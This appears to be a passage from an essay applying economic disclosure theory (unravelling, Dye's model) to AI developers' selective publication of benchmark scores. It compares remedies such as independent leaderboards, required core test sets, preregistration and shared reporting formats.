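| 20, 35 | 27.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Every developer except the one with the worst model has a reason to publish, and that developer gains nothing by staying silent because readers can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman asked whether the law needs to require disclosure as well as ban lying, and the argument suggests that a ban on lying is enough when claims are easy to make and verify.

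In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. This result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. Readers of a benchmark table usually can't tell when results are being withheld.

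### When readers can't tell whether a developer ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave two explanations for why managers might withhold news that wouldn't help their competitors. One is that investors aren't sure the manager has any news. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

Suppose five more developers never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 50. If the developers with 20 and 35 stay silent, the models of the seven silent developers average (20 + 35 + 5 × 50) ÷ 7 = 43.6. The developer with 50 still publishes. The one with 35 now prefers to stay silent and have readers assume a score of 43.6, although it would have published if readers had known that everyone ran the test. B's developer can also benefit from silence, because readers can't tell it apart from developers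 like D's that never ran the test.

Readers in this case know that some developers are hiding bad scores, and their estimate of 43.6 is right on average. Withholding a bad score still helps a developer because readers can't tell which developers are hiding one.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a general formula for Dye's model. If p is the share of developers that never ran the test, the others publish only scores above a threshold T, which satisfies:

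p × (average score − T) = (1 − p) × (area under the cumulative distribution of scores up to T)

The left side measures how much the untested models raise readers' estimate for silence, and the right side measures how much the hidden bad scores lower it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average is 50 and the area is T² ÷ 200, which gives:

| Developers that never ran the test | Lowest score anyone publishes | Share of blanks that hide a score |
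|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| 10% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 48.7 | 5% |

As with the pass mark for refusals, a missing score is weaker evidence of a bad result when fewer developers run the test. This makes bad results easier to hide. If 90% of developers never run the test, nearly half of those that do keep their results private. Many AI benchmarks are probably closer to this case, since Baack and colleagues found that 38.5% of them appeared in only one release.

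These models leave out some reasons to disclose bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study of company earnings forecasts, which found that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for staying silent, and the same may be true of AI developers.

### Which remedies address which problem

A developer gains from omission when it can choose after seeing the result and readers can't tell that it made a choice. The main proposals deal with these two conditions to different degrees:

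| Remedy | Can the developer choose after seeing the score? | Can readers tell whether the developer ran the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard runs every test | No | Not needed, since the leaderboard has its own score |
| Required core set | Only by leaving the ranking | Yes, for ranked models |
| Registration before results | Yes, but the missing result is conspicuous | Usually |
| List of tests run but not published | Yes | Yes, if the list is complete |
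| Shared reporting format | Yes | No |

**Leaderboards that run every test** are the most direct solution to omission. Artificial Analysis' current index combines nine evaluations covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them is a private test of long office tasks, described in the company's *AI Model Evaluations*. A private test is hard for developers to train for, but outsiders can't check its questions.

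Running all the tests also prevents developers from choosing flattering settings. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to different settings, which testers often don't report.

The cost of testing depends heavily on the model. A chart reproduced by Willison shows DeepSeek V4 Flash costing about $0.03 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while higher-scoring models cost $0.40 to $3. Epoch takes some results from outside sources because running those tests itself would be too expensive. It also can't test models that a company uses only internally.

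The tester still decides which tests to include, and omissions at that stage are easy to overlook. When HELM launched, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, listed what the first version lacked, including languages other than English and tasks such as copywriting. A fixed set of tests also becomes outdated. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models. The leaderboard for one of them, HarmBench, has since grown to 81 models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now marks the benchmark as saturated. HELM also asked for harmful content directly, while the original HarmBench disguises its requests with 16 methods of attack, so a full column of scores can be less informative than the benchmark's name suggests.

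Independent testers make mistakes too. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) publishes every request and response, which lets outsiders look for errors. In June 2026 it added a notice that a bug had affected the leaderboard's first version.

Under **a required core set**, the leaderboard ranks only models with scores on every test in a fixed list. Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that if no applicant has an innocent reason for a gap, a college can force full disclosure by rejecting everyone who leaves something out. In the four-model example, B's developer would have to publish the 35 or lose B's place in the ranking, and D's developer would have to pay for two more tests. The rule has no effect on tests outside the core, where developers could still publish only their good results.

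**Registering tests before results are known** is common in other fields. The drug-trial guidance on planning analyses in advance is one example, and *Identification Design* (2025) describes others from economics. The American Economic Association requires researchers to register field experiments before submitting papers about them to its journals. The *Journal of Development Economics* goes further and offers to accept studies in principle before their results are known.

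If B's developer had registered all four tests, it could still withhold the result on Z, but readers would know it had planned to run that test. They could then treat the missing result as bad news, so Grossman's argument would apply again. The developer could get around this by testing B in secret first and registering only the tests B did well on.

Outside researchers can close that loophole by registering their plans before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did so in a study of how easily researchers can get the result they want by trying different models and settings. On March 25, 2026, it fixed its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and criteria for choosing future models, then tested the six eligible models that four companies released afterwards.

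Plans often have to change, so a registration needs a public record of changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proposes registering an evaluation's settings, reporting ties as ties and keeping every negative result. Its own record contains 147 amendments, which would leave plenty of room for selective reporting if nobody had logged them.

Few benchmark projects seem to do this yet. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the automated collection could have missed some registrations.

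**Listing tests run but not published** would show readers which developers ran a test, which they can't see in Dye's model, without revealing a score. In the example with ten developers, readers could separate the five that never ran the test from the two hiding a 20 and a 35. They would estimate 27.5 for those two, so the developer with 35 would benefit from publishing. But the list has the same weaknesses as a "not run" label on a safety scorecard. Somebody has to check it against the developer's records, and a developer can avoid it by not running tests it expects to do badly on.

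**Shared formats** make published results easier to compare. Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever to record who ran a test, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. It keeps conflicting results side by side, and contributors can correct or retract a record but not silently change it. Automatic converters reduce the work of contributing. Reusing the collected results avoids rerunning all the evaluations, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by a conservative estimate.

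*Evaluation Cards* adds a display that flags missing information about each result. It doesn't penalise developers for gaps or grade them, because it aims to make reporting choices visible rather than enforce a standard. Its own data show how much is missing:

- 96.5% of results lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test.
- For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers filled in 0.0% of those settings and outsiders 16.6%.
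- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all pairs.
- The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

Both projects depend on voluntary contributions, so neither can record a score that nobody submits. If B's developer used Every Eval Ever to report only its scores on W, X and Y, readers would learn more about those scores but still wouldn't know how B performs on Z.

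### When developers have good reasons to withhold

Publishing a score can hurt a developer regardless of how good the score is, such as by helping competitors. Smith's notes include a model in which every disclosure does the same amount of harm. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers hide every score below twice that amount. For example, if publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points, scores below 20 stay hidden, even though readers know that every developer ran the test.

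Security risks from disclosure are different because they can rise with the score, as with tests of hacking ability. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer of this kind of risk, in which a firm may disclose only moderate results when good news could prompt an outsider to act against it. If developers withhold high scores for this reason, a rule that treats every missing score as a bad one would misjudge the most capable models.

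A developer may also withhold a result because the test is faulty. Epoch found that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they received no credit for answers in the wrong format. The scores were correct under the test's rules but were weak evidence of the models' knowledge of science. A developer with such a result could publish it with an explanation and let readers judge the objection. Withholding it leaves the developer to decide whether the test is fair, and developers are more likely to look for faults in tests on which their models did badly.

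Expense is the hardest reason for omitting a score to accommodate, because any rule strict enough to stop B's developer from hiding a score also penalises D's for saving money. Krishnaswamy and colleagues make the same point about immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider some of this unavoidable, since a lender that approved applicants who provided no information would have to approve everyone who chose to provide none. A leaderboard can reduce the burden by choosing cheap tests for its core set or by paying for the missing runs, which for D are Y and Z.
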